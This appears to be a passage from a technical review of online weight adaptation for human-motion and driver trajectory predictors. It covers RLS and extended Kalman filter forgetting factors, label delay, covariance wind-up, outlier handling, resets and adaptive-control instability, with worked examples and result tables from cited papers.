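Wang, Hu and Liu (2021), in *Online Adaptation of Neural Network Models by Modified Extended Kalman Filter*, applied the filter to drivers. Their predictor first forecasts a goal position three seconds ahead, and a second network then forecasts the path towards it. They adapted only the second network, because the true goal becomes known too late to learn from. They trained on an intersection and tested on other data from the same intersection and on a roundabout. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* reports the same tests at greater length, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. (Both print Pₜ on the right-hand side of the covariance line, where Pₜ₋₁ belongs.)

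To find out why an update helps or fails, Wang, Hu and Liu measured four errors after each one:

- the error on the past steps that the update learned from;
- the error on the same number of steps into the future;
- the error over a full three seconds, forecast from the past moment;
- the error over the next three seconds, forecast from the present.

Learning from more past steps reduced the first and third errors by more. The second and fourth errors matched the results reported earlier, with a short-term gain that peaked at about three steps and almost no gain over three seconds. The updated weights therefore fitted the driver's earlier path over the full horizon, but this barely improved predictions for the next three seconds.

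They also tried the filter on seven sets of weights in turn, covering the encoder, the recurrent part of the decoder and the decoder's three final layers. The last layer usually gave the best results. Learning from more than about seven steps made the forecasts worse. For the headline results, they chose the best-performing layer, apparently on the same data they used for scoring, so the reported improvements are probably somewhat overstated.

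| Average displacement error (m) | Frozen | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection, 0.3 s ahead | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Intersection, 3 s ahead | 0.305 | 0.301 |
| Roundabout, 0.3 s ahead | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Roundabout, 3 s ahead | 0.815 | 0.815 |

The 28% improvement at the roundabout amounts to 2 cm. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* describes such improvements as valuable in close encounters, but 2 cm is unlikely to change what a planner does. In the same tests, a different predictor, Trajectron++, had a frozen error of only 0.015 m over 0.3 seconds at the roundabout, so at that range a better frozen design reduced error more than adaptation did. Trajectron++ forecasts accelerations and steering and passes them through a vehicle motion model, so its paths are always physically possible. Over three seconds, however, its error was 1.25 m, which was worse than the adapted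 predictor's.

Updating from three past steps was the most accurate setting, but it took about 0.1 seconds per sample, and the forecast took about 0.02 seconds more. With ten readings per second, this was slightly too slow on the test computer, although faster code might fix that.

### Last-layer updates across driving datasets

Park and colleagues tested the same filter on larger shifts by training a predictor on one driving dataset and running it on another. The filter updated only the last layer of the decoder, after the full horizon had passed. The table gives the minADE over six predicted paths.

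| Trained on → tested on | Horizon | Frozen (m) | Last-layer EKF (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION → nuScenes | 3 s | 1.047 | 0.892 | −15% |
| INTERACTION → Lyft | 3 s | 1.391 | 0.746 | −46% |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 3 s | 0.431 | 0.405 | −6% |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 6 s | 1.122 | 1.006 | −10% |
| Waymo → Lyft | 6 s | 0.621 | 0.615 | −1% |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 6 s | 1.153 | 1.117 | −3% |

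Here, unlike at the roundabout, the update improved forecasts over a full three seconds. One likely reason is that a gap between datasets affects every road user in the same way and lasts for the whole test, so old labels stay useful, whereas a driver's speed and braking can change within seconds. The best waiting time differed accordingly. Over the three-second horizon, learning from all 30 steps gave an average error of 0.691 m, compared with 0.913 m for learning from 15. The number of past steps should therefore depend on how long the shift lasts.

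Park and colleagues attribute the weaker six-second results to fewer updates in those tests. The filter was also too slow, processing 3.3 frames per second when the three-second tests needed ten. Park and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they may also have tuned the filter less carefully than their own.

They then varied how many layers they updated when moving from nuScenes to Lyft, this time with gradient descent. The frozen network had a minADE of 1.108 m. Updating the decoder reduced it to 0.864 m. Updating the encoder as well reduced it to 0.840 m but slightly increased the endpoint error. Also updating the input layers for the tracks and the map raised the minADE to 0.942 m. Deeper updates kept helping only when the adaptation also trained the network to reconstruct hidden parts of the scene, a task it had been pretrained on. For a predictor without this pretraining,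 it is safer to start by updating only the decoder.

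## Setting how fast the model follows new data

The forgetting factor λ largely determines how quickly RLS or the modified EKF recovers after behaviour changes. Lowering λ discounts old samples faster, so the weights adapt sooner but average out less of the tracking noise. Late labels and slow updates add delays that no choice of λ can remove.

### The trade-off with one weight

Suppose a frozen predictor is accurate except that one worker reaches a distance θ further left than the people in the training data. The adapted predictor adds an estimate of θ, written θ̂, to the frozen predictor's forecasts. Each new reading gives a measurement m of θ, with tracking noise of standard deviation σ.

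RLS then has a single weight and a constant input φ = 1. Its matrix F does the same job as the EKF's covariance P, and most of the literature calls both P. With one weight, the RLS update is 1/Pₜ = λ/Pₜ₋₁ + φ². Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, show that with a constant input P settles at (1 − λ)/φ². The weight update becomes

θ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(mₜ − θ̂ₜ₋₁),

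so the gain is 1 − λ. Three results follow.

- **Sudden change.** Each update multiplies the remaining error by λ, which leaves a fraction λᵏ after k steps.
- **Steady drift.** If θ moves by δ per step, a lag L grows to L + δ before the next update multiplies it by λ. The lag stops growing when L = λ(L + δ), which gives L = δλ/(1 − λ).
- **Noise.** Each update multiplies the variance V of the estimate by λ² and adds (1 − λ)²σ². It settles at V = σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

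At ten readings per second, these formulas give:

| λ | Time to halve the error | Time to remove 90% | Lag behind a drift of δ per step | Noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 4δ | 0.33σ |
| 0.9 | 0.7 s | 2.2 s | 9δ | 0.23σ |
| 0.95 | 1.4 s | 4.5 s | 19δ | 0.16σ |
| 0.98 | 3.4 s | 11 s | 49δ | 0.10σ |
| 0.99 | 6.9 s | 23 s | 99δ | 0.07σ |
| 0.999 | 69 s | 230 s | 999δ | 0.02σ |

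Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes recovery about ten times faster and roughly triples the noise. With λ = 1, the estimate is a plain average of all the data so far, so it responds more slowly as data accumulate. If the worker's reach changes after ten minutes, halving the error takes another ten minutes.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values of λ. Goel and colleagues give 0.99 to 0.9999, say the value is usually found by trial and error, and warn that RLS is often extremely sensitive to it. At ten readings per second, the time for a reading's weight to halve runs from 1.4 seconds to almost 12 minutes across the two ranges. The right value also depends on the sampling rate, because λ applies per step. A system that moves from 10 to 20 readings per second needs √0.99 ≈ 0.995 to forget old data at the same rate per second as it did with 0.99.

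In the EKF, σ_q, the assumed drift of the weights, also keeps the gain from falling to zero. With one weight, φ = 1 and λ = 1, the gain settles near √(σ_q/σ_r) when σ_q is much smaller than the measurement noise σ_r. A σ_q of σ_r/10,000 therefore has about the same effect as λ = 0.99, so engineers need to tune the two together.

### Choosing a value

Suppose the worker's reach drifts by 0.1 mm per step and the tracking noise is 10 mm. With λ = 0.99, the estimate lags by 9.9 mm and has 0.7 mm of noise. With λ = 0.9, the lag is 0.9 mm and the noise 2.3 mm. Adding the squares of the two errors and minimising the sum gives approximately

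1 − λ = (2δ/σ)^(2/3),

or λ ≈ 0.93 here, with a total error of about 2.3 mm.

For sudden changes of size J that occur every N steps, the same method gives 1 − λ ≈ J/(σ√N). A 40 mm change every ten minutes (N = 6,000) again gives λ ≈ 0.95. This λ minimises the average error but takes about four seconds to reduce a 40 mm error to 5 mm. If the robot's planner needs that reduction within two seconds (20 steps), λ can be at most (5/40)^(1/20) ≈ 0.90.

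An engineer can therefore choose λ as follows:

1. Estimate σ from the scatter of the frozen predictor's errors over a short stretch of steady behaviour.
2. Estimate δ from the earlier plot of one person's responses to similar inputs.
3. Decide how large a sudden change the system must handle, and how quickly. This sets an upper limit on λ.
4. Calculate the noise at that limit. If it is too high for the planner, no single λ meets both requirements, and the tracking or the planner's safety margins have to improve.
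5. Replay recordings with several values around the result, because real inputs vary and real noise is rarely independent from one reading to the next.

The noise limit is tighter for models with more weights. With n weights and well-varied inputs, the noise variance in the forecast is roughly n times what it is with one weight. The small wrist network has 41 weights per output, so λ = 0.99 gives noise of about 0.45σ, compared with 0.07σ for one weight. At λ = 0.9, the filter effectively uses only about ten samples, too few to determine 41 weights.

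Another option is to run filters with several values of λ at once. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, corrected the forecasts of frozen models for electricity, weather and traffic data with six RLS filters, whose λ ranged from 0.99 to 1. For each predicted number, they took the median of the six corrected forecasts and the frozen model's own forecast. In nine of ten dataset-model pairs, the error was within 7% of that of the best single λ, which nobody could have known in advance, and in the tenth it was 24% higher.

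Picking the filter with the best score so far worked much worse than taking the median. On the weather data, its squared error was 10.5, compared with 0.8 for the median and 1.4 for the frozen model. The scores arrived late, so a filter that had begun to fail stayed in use. However, the median follows the majority even when most of the filters are slightly wrong.

### Label delay

The one-weight model so far has received each label at the next reading. As in the earlier error bound, labels that arrive d steps late add dδ to the lag, which becomes

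δλ/(1 − λ) + dδ.

At ten readings per second, the full label for a six-second forecast arrives after 60 steps. For the worker who drifts by 0.1 mm per step, that delay adds 6 mm of error, compared with the 1.3 mm that λ = 0.93 causes.

Six-second labels completed in the first six seconds after a sudden change mix old and new motion. The first label with only new motion is complete at six seconds, but it belongs to a forecast whose input came from before the change. Argoverse 2 uses a five-second history, so the first sample with both input and label entirely from after the change is complete at 11 seconds.

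Delay matters most for a predictor that otherwise adapts quickly. Replacing six-second labels with one-step labels would cut the time to remove 90% of an error from 8.2 to 2.3 seconds at λ = 0.9, but only from 29 to 23 seconds at λ = 0.99.

A longer delay can raise or lower the best λ, depending on how behaviour changes. Under steady drift, the 60-step delay lowers the best λ in the worker example from 0.93 to about 0.85, because any cut in lag now reduces the error more. In Fentazi and colleagues' data, the best λ instead rose as the labels became older, probably because conditions often fluctuated and returned. Such a fluctuation may have passed by the time a label arrives, so a long average is a better guide than the latest sample.

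The update also has to recompute the old forecast with the current weights before comparing it with the label, as Zhao and Shen did in their delay experiments. If it uses the original forecast's error, it keeps correcting a mistake it has already corrected. With one weight and a 60-step delay, the corrections overshoot once the gain exceeds about 0.006. Above about 0.026 the oscillations grow, so λ = 0.9, which gives a gain of 0.1, would make the predictor unstable.

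### One-step, partial and full labels

A shorter label carries less information about a car's speed. Suppose a predictor corrects its speed estimate using the distance the car covers during the label. If each position reading has 5 cm of noise, the measured distance has about 7 cm of noise, whatever the label's length. The table shows how far that noise would shift a six-second forecast if the predictor relied entirely on one label.

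| Part of the label used | Wait | Error from noise at six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.1 s | 4.2 m |
| First second | 1 s | 0.42 m |
| First three seconds | 3 s | 0.14 m |
| All six seconds | 6 s | 0.07 m |

A method that learns from one-step labels therefore needs a small gain to average many of them. Ten successive one-step distances add up to the distance traveled in one second, so collecting the same information takes a second either way. But with one-step labels, the predictor can respond within a few steps to a change much larger than the noise, and average for longer when the change is small. These labels cannot help predict a later decision, such as a turn four seconds ahead, if the first step looks the same whichever way the car goes.

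A model can update on partial labels instead of waiting for complete ones. Three seconds after a forecast, the first three seconds of its label are available, and an update can use them. But fitting these early steps changes weights that the later steps share, which could make the later predictions worse.

Fentazi and colleagues found mixed results with partial labels. On a dataset of electricity-transformer readings, the published method COSA had a squared error of 1.02 when it learned from partial labels. Delaying the labels by one more horizon, which switched the partial updates off, lowered the error to 0.90, and they concluded that the partial updates appeared to hurt. On another transformer dataset, the same extra delay raised COSA's error from 1.73 to 1.88, although older full labels may explain that rise.

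Another option is to treat what the model learns from early labels as temporary. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) trains a base model only on complete labels. It then adapts the model to labels estimated from partial feedback, uses that version for current predictions, and discards the changes, so errors in the early labels cannot build up in the base model. According to the paper, the temporary version may be no better than the base model, and discarding it can lose useful information. A motion predictor could do the same, updating its lasting weights on full six-second labels and its temporary weights on the most recent second or two.

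Other methods look for change in the inputs, which arrive without delay. Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, estimates how the current input differs from the latest fully labelled sample and rescales the model's weights accordingly. They trained it on shuffled historical data to give it many examples of change. It cut the average forecast error by 21.9% across several models on five datasets. *Unmix Drift* (2026) makes a similar temporary adjustment for each forecast. Both methods need the change to show in the input. If a driver starts braking later at junctions but approaches them as before, methods of this kind can't detect the change until the driver reaches a junction.

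### Computing time as a further delay

Slow updates also delay learning. Abuduweili and Liu's EKF update of a whole encoder takes 0.41 seconds, so a system with ten readings per second could learn from only every fifth one.

If the predictor updates on only every fifth reading and λ stays the same, it takes five times as long to recover. At λ = 0.98, the halving time rises from 3.4 to 17 seconds. Lowering λ to 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 restores the recovery speed but raises the noise from 0.10σ to 0.22σ, because the filter averages a fifth as many readings. A gradient descent update takes 0.08 seconds, which fits between readings but leaves only 0.02 seconds for everything else. Updating separate weights for each of 20 cars in turn takes 1.6 seconds per round.

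Fentazi and colleagues reduced the computation by using many small filters. Each filter corrects a single predicted number from four inputs, including the frozen model's forecast. Each number has six filters, and all the filters together update 4,032 weights in 56 microseconds on one processor core. The update is fast because each P has only 16 entries, whereas one filter for all 4,032 weights would need a P with 16 million. A motion predictor could correct its forecast positions in the same way, but small corrections cannot turn a straight path into a left turn.

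*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measures how time limits affect the value of adaptation. It tests nine methods that adapt an image classifier without labels, using photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. In one test, a batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, which is about as long as the frozen model needs to process one. If a method was still processing an earlier batch, it missed the new one, and every image in the missed batch counted as wrong.

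| Method | Time per batch | Batches answered | Accuracy on answered batches | Accuracy on all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41 ms | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| ETA | 98 ms | 41% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

An adapted model beats the frozen one here only if its accuracy on the batches it answers exceeds the frozen model's accuracy divided by the share of batches the adapted model answers. CMF would have needed 72% accuracy on its answered batches. It was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without time limits, but it lost 211 of 240 timed comparisons, including some that reduced the value of late answers or limited total update time.

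The loss would usually be smaller for a motion predictor, because a vehicle can keep forecasting with its old weights while an update runs on another processor, so a slow update need not cause a missed forecast. The results also depended on how tight the time limits were. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without time limits (rank correlation 0.97). Comparisons made without time limits are therefore still useful for updates that finish well within the time available.

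Stopping updates too early can also make a model fail. In tests with a fixed budget, Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of update time per corruption and then froze the weights. Five of the six gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is random guessing among 1,000 classes. They attribute the collapse to running statistics of the inputs that had not yet settled. The sixth method kept the statistics computed during training and stayed at 32%. An engineer whose system may stop updating under heavy load should test the predictor with the weights it would have at that moment.

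### Covariance wind-up

The one-weight formulas assume a constant input, but people stop and start. While the input is zero, P grows by a factor of λ⁻ᵏ over k steps. This growth, called covariance wind-up, can make RLS overcorrect after a pause.

The earlier wrist predictor forecasts each movement as θ times the last one. With movements of 10 mm and λ = 0.99, P settles at 0.01/100 = 0.0001, and the gain on θ's error is 0.01. The worker then rests for a minute. After 600 steps with no movement, P has grown 416-fold to 0.042. When the hand next moves 10 mm, the gain on that sample is

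Pφ²/(λ + Pφ²) = 4.2/(0.99 + 4.2) ≈ 0.81.

Suppose the next movement measures 13 mm instead of the forecast 10 mm, perhaps because of tracking noise. Before the rest, this error would have moved θ from 1 to 1.003, but now it moves θ to 1.24. The predictor uses each forecast as input for the next one, so after another 10 mm movement, its ten-step forecast puts the hand almost 400 mm away instead of 100 mm.

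If the hand trembles by 0.5 mm per step instead of staying completely still, P settles at 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so the first real movement causes almost the same jump.

With many weights, wind-up can happen even while the agent is moving. When a car drives straight at constant speed, the last layer receives nearly the same features at every step. RLS learns how to combine those features but nothing about the other directions in weight space, where P keeps growing. When the car changes lane, the features change, and the enlarged P turns the first errors into large weight changes. This also happens in the EKF, even when λ = 1, because its σ_q term enlarges P in those directions.

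The prediction error does not show whether the data are informing all the weights. Goel and colleagues prove that, without noise, it converges to zero whether or not the inputs vary. In one of their examples, two different constant inputs both drove the error to zero, but the weights settled at different, incorrect values. P's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, is a better indicator. If it keeps rising, the data are not informing some of the weights.

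Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics*, show how severe wind-up can become. In a 250-second simulation with changing wheel slip and friction, they used RLS with λ = 0.98 to update a model of a two-wheeled robot's own motion. Some versions used bell-shaped features, each close to zero unless the robot was near a particular place. With ordinary forgetting, the size of P reached about 10⁴⁶, and the average one-step error was 150 times that of the frozen model.

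### Preventing wind-up

Gu and colleagues tested four ways of controlling P. The table gives the average one-step error, which combines position and heading.

| Method | Bell-shaped features | Polynomial features |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.0130 | not tested |
| Ordinary forgetting | 1.95 | 0.0020 |
| Freeze P while errors are small | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| Skip the whole update while errors are small | 0.0046 | 0.0020 |
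| Rescale P to a constant total | 0.0056 | 0.0045 |
| Forget only in the direction of new data | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |

All four methods prevented the failure with bell-shaped features. With polynomial features, which did not cause the failure, the last two methods more than doubled the error. Gu and colleagues conclude that these methods protect against failure but do not reliably improve accuracy.

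Freezing P gave the most accurate one-step predictions, but it needs an error threshold. The same threshold froze P on 98% of steps with one set of features and 3% with the other. The ranking also changed with the forecast horizon. With bell-shaped features at 50 steps ahead, freezing P gave an error of 0.32, while forgetting only in the direction of new data gave 0.17. Engineers who need forecasts several seconds long should therefore compare the methods at that horizon.

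The simplest safeguard is an upper limit on P. In the wrist example, a limit of 0.001, ten times P's normal value, would reduce the gain after the rest from 0.81 to 0.09, and θ would rise to 1.03 instead of 1.24. Fentazi and colleagues limited the average diagonal entry of P to 10. This raised the error by at most 2.8% on datasets with few variables and kept it from exploding on the datasets with 321 and 862 variables. But some individual filters on those two datasets still had errors in the thousands, and only taking the median across filters kept these out of the final forecast.

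The last method in the table, directional forgetting, is the version from *SIFt-RLS* (2024). It discounts old information only in the direction where the new sample adds information, and it makes no update when the input is close to zero, so P stays bounded however long the agent rests. In some older versions, parts of the gain can fall to zero, so the filter may stop following changes in some directions, according to *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020).

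Abuduweili and Liu smooth P by averaging each new value with the previous one, which slows wind-up but does not stop it. They put 30% of the weight on the old value. With that weight and λ = 0.98, P still grows by 1.4% per step, instead of 2%, in directions the data give no information about.

Variable forgetting keeps λ near 1 while errors are small and lowers it when they grow, so that P hardly grows during a rest and the filter adapts faster after a change. Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie published an early version in 1981. A simple rule for the wrist is λ = 1 − e²/10,000, where e is the latest error in millimetres. A typical error of 10 mm gives λ = 0.99, and a 40 mm error gives 0.84. Errors of 0.5 mm during a rest give 0.999975, so P grows by only 1.5% in a minute. The rule needs a lower limit on λ, since a 100 mm error would otherwise make it zero. A misread position can also lower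 λ, just when the filter should ignore the data.

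## Keeping bad samples and bad updates from raising the error

An update can make the next forecasts worse in several ways. The predictor may learn a tracking glitch as if it were the person's behaviour. The step may be too large because P has wound up, the learning rate suits slower movements, or the EKF's straight-line approximation fails far from the old weights. The weights may also drift from their trained values over many small updates, none of which noticeably raises the error at the time.

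### Three safeguards for the Kalman filter

Abuduweili and Liu added three safeguards to their modified EKF:

1. **Smoothing the step.** The filter moves the weights by 70% of the newly calculated step plus 30% of the previous move, so Vₜ = 0.3Vₜ₋₁ + 0.7Kₜ(yₜ − ŷₜ).
2. **Smoothing P.** It averages the new covariance with the old one in the same proportions.
3. **Sorting samples by error.** It updates once on an "easy" sample, whose error is below a threshold ξ₁, and twice on a "hard" one, whose error lies between ξ₁ and a higher threshold ξ₂. It skips any "anomaly" with an error above ξ₂.

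To set the thresholds, they recommend running the filter on validation recordings with one update per sample and ranking the errors. They suggest setting ξ₁ between the 50% and 95% quantiles (the values that 50% and 95% of the errors fall below) and ξ₂ between the 99.9% and 100% quantiles. Their experiments used the 50% and 99.9% quantiles. The table gives the mean squared error with each safeguard added alone and with all three.

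| Added to the modified EKF | Wrists (dm²) | Change | Vehicles (m²) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.788 | | 2.157 | |
| Step smoothing | 2.790 | +0.1% | 2.156 | 0.0% |
| P smoothing | 2.775 | −0.5% | 2.123 | −1.6% |
| Sorting by error | 2.749 | −1.4% | 2.122 | −1.6% |
| All three | 2.746 | −1.5% | 2.092 | −3.0% |

Step smoothing barely changed the error. Abuduweili and Liu suggest that this is because the EKF's step, unlike a gradient step, already reflects past data. Smoothing also cannot do much against a glitch, because it delays part of a bad step without shrinking the total. The filter applies 70% of the step at once, 21% at the next reading and 6% at the one after, and the total approaches 100%.

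Smoothing P has a similar limit. The formula for P does not contain the prediction error, so a misread label does not affect P directly. Smoothing mainly reduces the effect of unusual inputs, which change P through the Jacobian.

Abuduweili and Liu compared the sorting rule with two simpler rules on the vehicle data. Sorting by error performed best, with an error of 2.122 m². Using every sample twice gave 2.136 m², and assigning samples to the three groups at random, in the same proportions, gave 2.140 m². Using every sample twice achieved 60% of the improvement from sorting, so much of the benefit probably came from a larger effective gain.

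These gaps are small compared with the spread of the vehicle errors noted earlier, so they may be noise. We also cannot tell from the average error whether skipping anomalies prevents transient errors. This could be tested directly by inserting artificial glitches into the recordings and comparing the highest errors with and without skipping.

### How much weight a large error should get

In a linear model without forgetting, updating twice on one sample has the same effect as updating once with the assumed measurement noise σ_r halved. If the weights and the measurement noise contribute equally to the uncertainty in the forecast, the first update removes half the error and halves P. The second removes a third of what is left, so a third of the original error remains, as it does after a single update with σ_r halved. The sorting rule therefore gives easy samples a weight of 1, hard samples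 2 and anomalies 0.

The choice of threshold matters because the number of updates drops from 2 to 0 there. For the earlier worker whose reach differs from the training data by a distance θ, with λ = 0.9 (a gain of 0.1) and tracking noise of 10 mm, half the errors in steady conditions are below 7 mm and 99.9% are below 34 mm. With the threshold at 34 mm, two updates on a 33 mm error move the estimate by about 6 mm, while a 35 mm error does not move it.

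*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that reduces the weight gradually instead. For each sample with error e, it multiplies the assumed noise variance by 1 + e²/c², where c is a soft threshold. With c = 30 mm in the worker example, a 10 mm error moves the estimate by 0.9 mm instead of 1 mm, and a 60 mm error moves it by 1.3 mm instead of 6 mm. At the filter's normal P, no single reading can move the estimate by more than about 1.6 mm. The paper proves a general form of this limit for suitable weight functions, and the update takes about as much computation as an ordinary Kalman filter's. The tests include neural networks that learn online.

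Abuduweili and Liu treat a moderately large error as evidence that the weights are out of date and learn more from it, whereas Duran-Martin and colleagues treat it as evidence of a bad reading and learn less. The first approach suits cases where tracking is clean and behaviour is changing, and the second suits cases where tracking is noisy and behaviour is steady.

### When a real change looks like bad data

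Screening can prevent a predictor from adapting at all. Suppose the worker picks up a longer tool and the reach shifts by 80 mm. Every later error is about 80 mm, so the filter rejects each sample as an anomaly unless noise happens to bring the error below 34 mm. The table shows how rarely that happens at ten readings per second.

| Size of the real change | Samples accepted at first | Average wait for the first update |
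|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 27% | 0.4 s |
| 60 mm | 0.5% | 21 s |
| 80 mm | 0.0002% | 13 hours |

When Abduweili and Liu's algorithm skips a sample, it also leaves P unchanged, so the filter does not become more responsive as it skips more samples. Their paper does not include a remedy. The version of Duran-Martin and colleagues' filter that rejects samples has the same problem, because its threshold depends only on the measurement noise.

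Smaller shifts also cause more rejections, because the thresholds come from validation data, which resemble the training data. If the typical error doubles at a new site, a threshold that accepts 99.9% of validation samples rejects 10% of the new samples instead of 0.1%.

The simplest remedy is to count consecutive rejections. Random noise alone would almost never cause five in a row, so after five the system accepts the readings, and keeps accepting them until the error is back below the threshold. It can also raise P then to make the first steps larger. In the next table, raising P from its usual 0.1 to 1 increases the first gain from 0.1 to 0.53. The last column shows the harm done if the 80 mm error was a one-second tracking fault, for example because the tracker followed someone else's hand. The calculations ignore noise and use each accepted sample once.

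| Rule | Time to cut a real 80 mm error to 8 mm | Shift in the estimate after a one-second glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Use every reading | 2.2 s | 52 mm |
| Reject every error above 34 mm | Many hours | 0 mm |
| Accept after five rejections in a row | 2.7 s | 33 mm |
| Accept after five and raise P | 1.2 s | 70 mm |
| Weight gradually, c = 30 mm | 2.7 s | 17 mm |

Gradual weighting does well on both measures here. It learns little from each reading at first, but forgetting keeps raising P, and the gain climbs from 0.01 to 0.16. With λ = 1 and σ_q = 0, P would not rise and recovery would take much longer.

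A one-second glitch and a real change look identical for the first second, so no rule can fully separate them from the errors alone. Engineers can set the rejection count based on how long tracking faults last in their own recordings. Other signals, such as the tracker's confidence or a jump that no hand could physically make, can settle some cases sooner.

Methods that explicitly detect changes also need protection from outliers. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) studies models that switch between several regimes, each with its own parameters. It uses Duran-Martin and colleagues' weighting but finds that it is not enough on its own, because outliers can still corrupt the estimate of which regime is active. Similarly, a predictor that resets whenever it detects a change could reset because of an outlier.

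### Returning to the trained weights

If updates have caused the error, the system can return to the trained weights. This helps only when the trained weights currently forecast better than the adapted ones. Suppose the predictor has adapted to a worker who reaches 40 mm to the left, and a colleague who moves like the people in the training data takes over. A reset removes the 40 mm error at once. If the first worker's reach instead moves from 40 to 120 mm, a reset raises the error from 80 to 120 mm. A sensible rule is to run a frozen copy of the trained predictor alongside the adapted one and reset when the frozen copy's recent error is clearly lower.

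*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares timed resets with resets triggered by signs that a model is about to fail, using classifiers rather than motion predictors. Resetting at fixed intervals of 1,000 gave an average accuracy of 7.7%, probably because the model lost what it had learned too often. Intervals of 10,000 to 50,000 gave 34.8% to 35.9%, and triggered resets gave 38.3%. Partial resets also worked, giving 35.4% when a fifth of the layers were reset, 37.9% for half and 37.3% for four fifths.

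A gentler option is to pull the weights slightly towards their trained values at every step, which control engineers call leakage. In the worker example, a pull of 1% per step would halve any drift within seven seconds once the worker stopped providing useful data. But the pull never stops, so the estimate for a steady 40 mm offset would stay at about 36 mm.

### Bursts after quiet periods

Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while a machine runs, has dealt with such failures for decades. One is the burst, a sudden large error after the system has seemed to work for a long time. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), Brian Anderson linked bursts in several widely used algorithms to inputs that vary too little to determine the parameters.

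The result closest to motion prediction comes from Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, because it does not need a control loop. It covers algorithms that fit a linear model, y = wᵀθ* + d, by reducing recent errors. Here w is the input, θ* the true weights and d a disturbance that never exceeds a small limit δ. The proof constructs a burst as follows:

1. Choose wrong weights θ₀, and keep the inputs so small that θ₀ and θ* give outputs within δ of each other.
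2. Let the disturbance equal that small difference. The data now fit θ₀ perfectly, so the algorithm converges to θ₀.
3. Make the input large in the direction in which θ₀ and θ* differ. The error jumps to about the size of the input times the distance between θ₀ and θ*.

The size of the burst barely depends on δ, so even a tiny disturbance can cause a large one.

The wrist predictor that forecasts each movement as θ times the last one can fail in this way. The true θ is 1, but while the worker rests, the hand trembles by 0.5 mm per reading and a tracking fault adds 0.1 mm in the direction of each movement. Fitting these data gives θ = 1.2 and reduces the one-step error to zero. When the worker next moves 10 mm in one reading, the ten-step forecast is 312 mm instead of 100 mm. Unlike wind-up, this can happen with a small, constant gain, because the weights are already wrong before the movement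 starts.

A dead zone skips the update when the error is smaller than the largest expected disturbance. Gu and colleagues' rule of skipping updates while errors are small is an example. In the wrist example, a limit of 0.2 mm would stop the predictor from learning the 0.1 mm fault. Tsakalis simulated an adaptive controller over repeated cycles of 85 time units with small signals and 15 with large ones. The dead zone made the bursts considerably smaller but raised the typical error when the signals were large.

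A second protection, projection, keeps the weights inside a set of allowed values. Limiting θ to between 0.9 and 1.1 would reduce the faulty ten-step forecast from 312 to 175 mm, but the predictor could no longer fit a worker whose movements shrink by 20% at each step. Tsakalis narrows the allowed set during use by ruling out parameters inconsistent with the measurements. In the simulation, this limited the bursts without the loss of accuracy that the dead zone caused.

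Neither protection solves the problem if the true weights change during the quiet period. Tsakalis proves that bursts can then occur without any disturbance, because small inputs carry almost no information about the change. For example, a worker may switch hands during a break, and the predictor cannot learn this until the next reach. The worst-case error grows with the range of weights the person could plausibly have.

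### Instability in feedback loops

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) proved that the update mechanism in a class of adaptive controllers has infinite gain, so its output can grow without limit relative to its input. The mechanism adds up the product of a signal w and the error e over time. If w = b + c sin ωt and e = a sin(ωt + φ), the product averages ½ac cos φ, so unless cos φ is zero, the parameter it updates keeps growing or shrinking as long as the oscillation lasts.

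This growth becomes dangerous when the machine responds with a delay. Every real machine has fast dynamics that its model omits, and at some frequency these can make a correction increase the error. A small, persistent disturbance can also change the parameters until the loop becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

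The paper caused so much debate that the 1985 journal version appeared with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. A later review, *Challenges of adaptive control*, reports that researchers now understand both bursting and this counterexample and can mitigate them. For example, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, prove that projection makes adaptive control robust to unmodelled dynamics if the machine is linear and its state measurable. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified. Slow updates are also risky, since Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe an instability of slow adaptation itself, which appears as a drift.

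A predictor that only observes people avoids this feedback loop, because its forecasts do not change what the people do. However, correcting the weights with the errors of old forecasts creates a delayed loop, as in the earlier example with a 60-step delay. A loop also forms if a robot moves according to the forecasts and the worker reacts to the robot. Testing on recordings cannot reveal this second loop, since the recorded person does not react.

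### Which guarantees carry over to neural predictors

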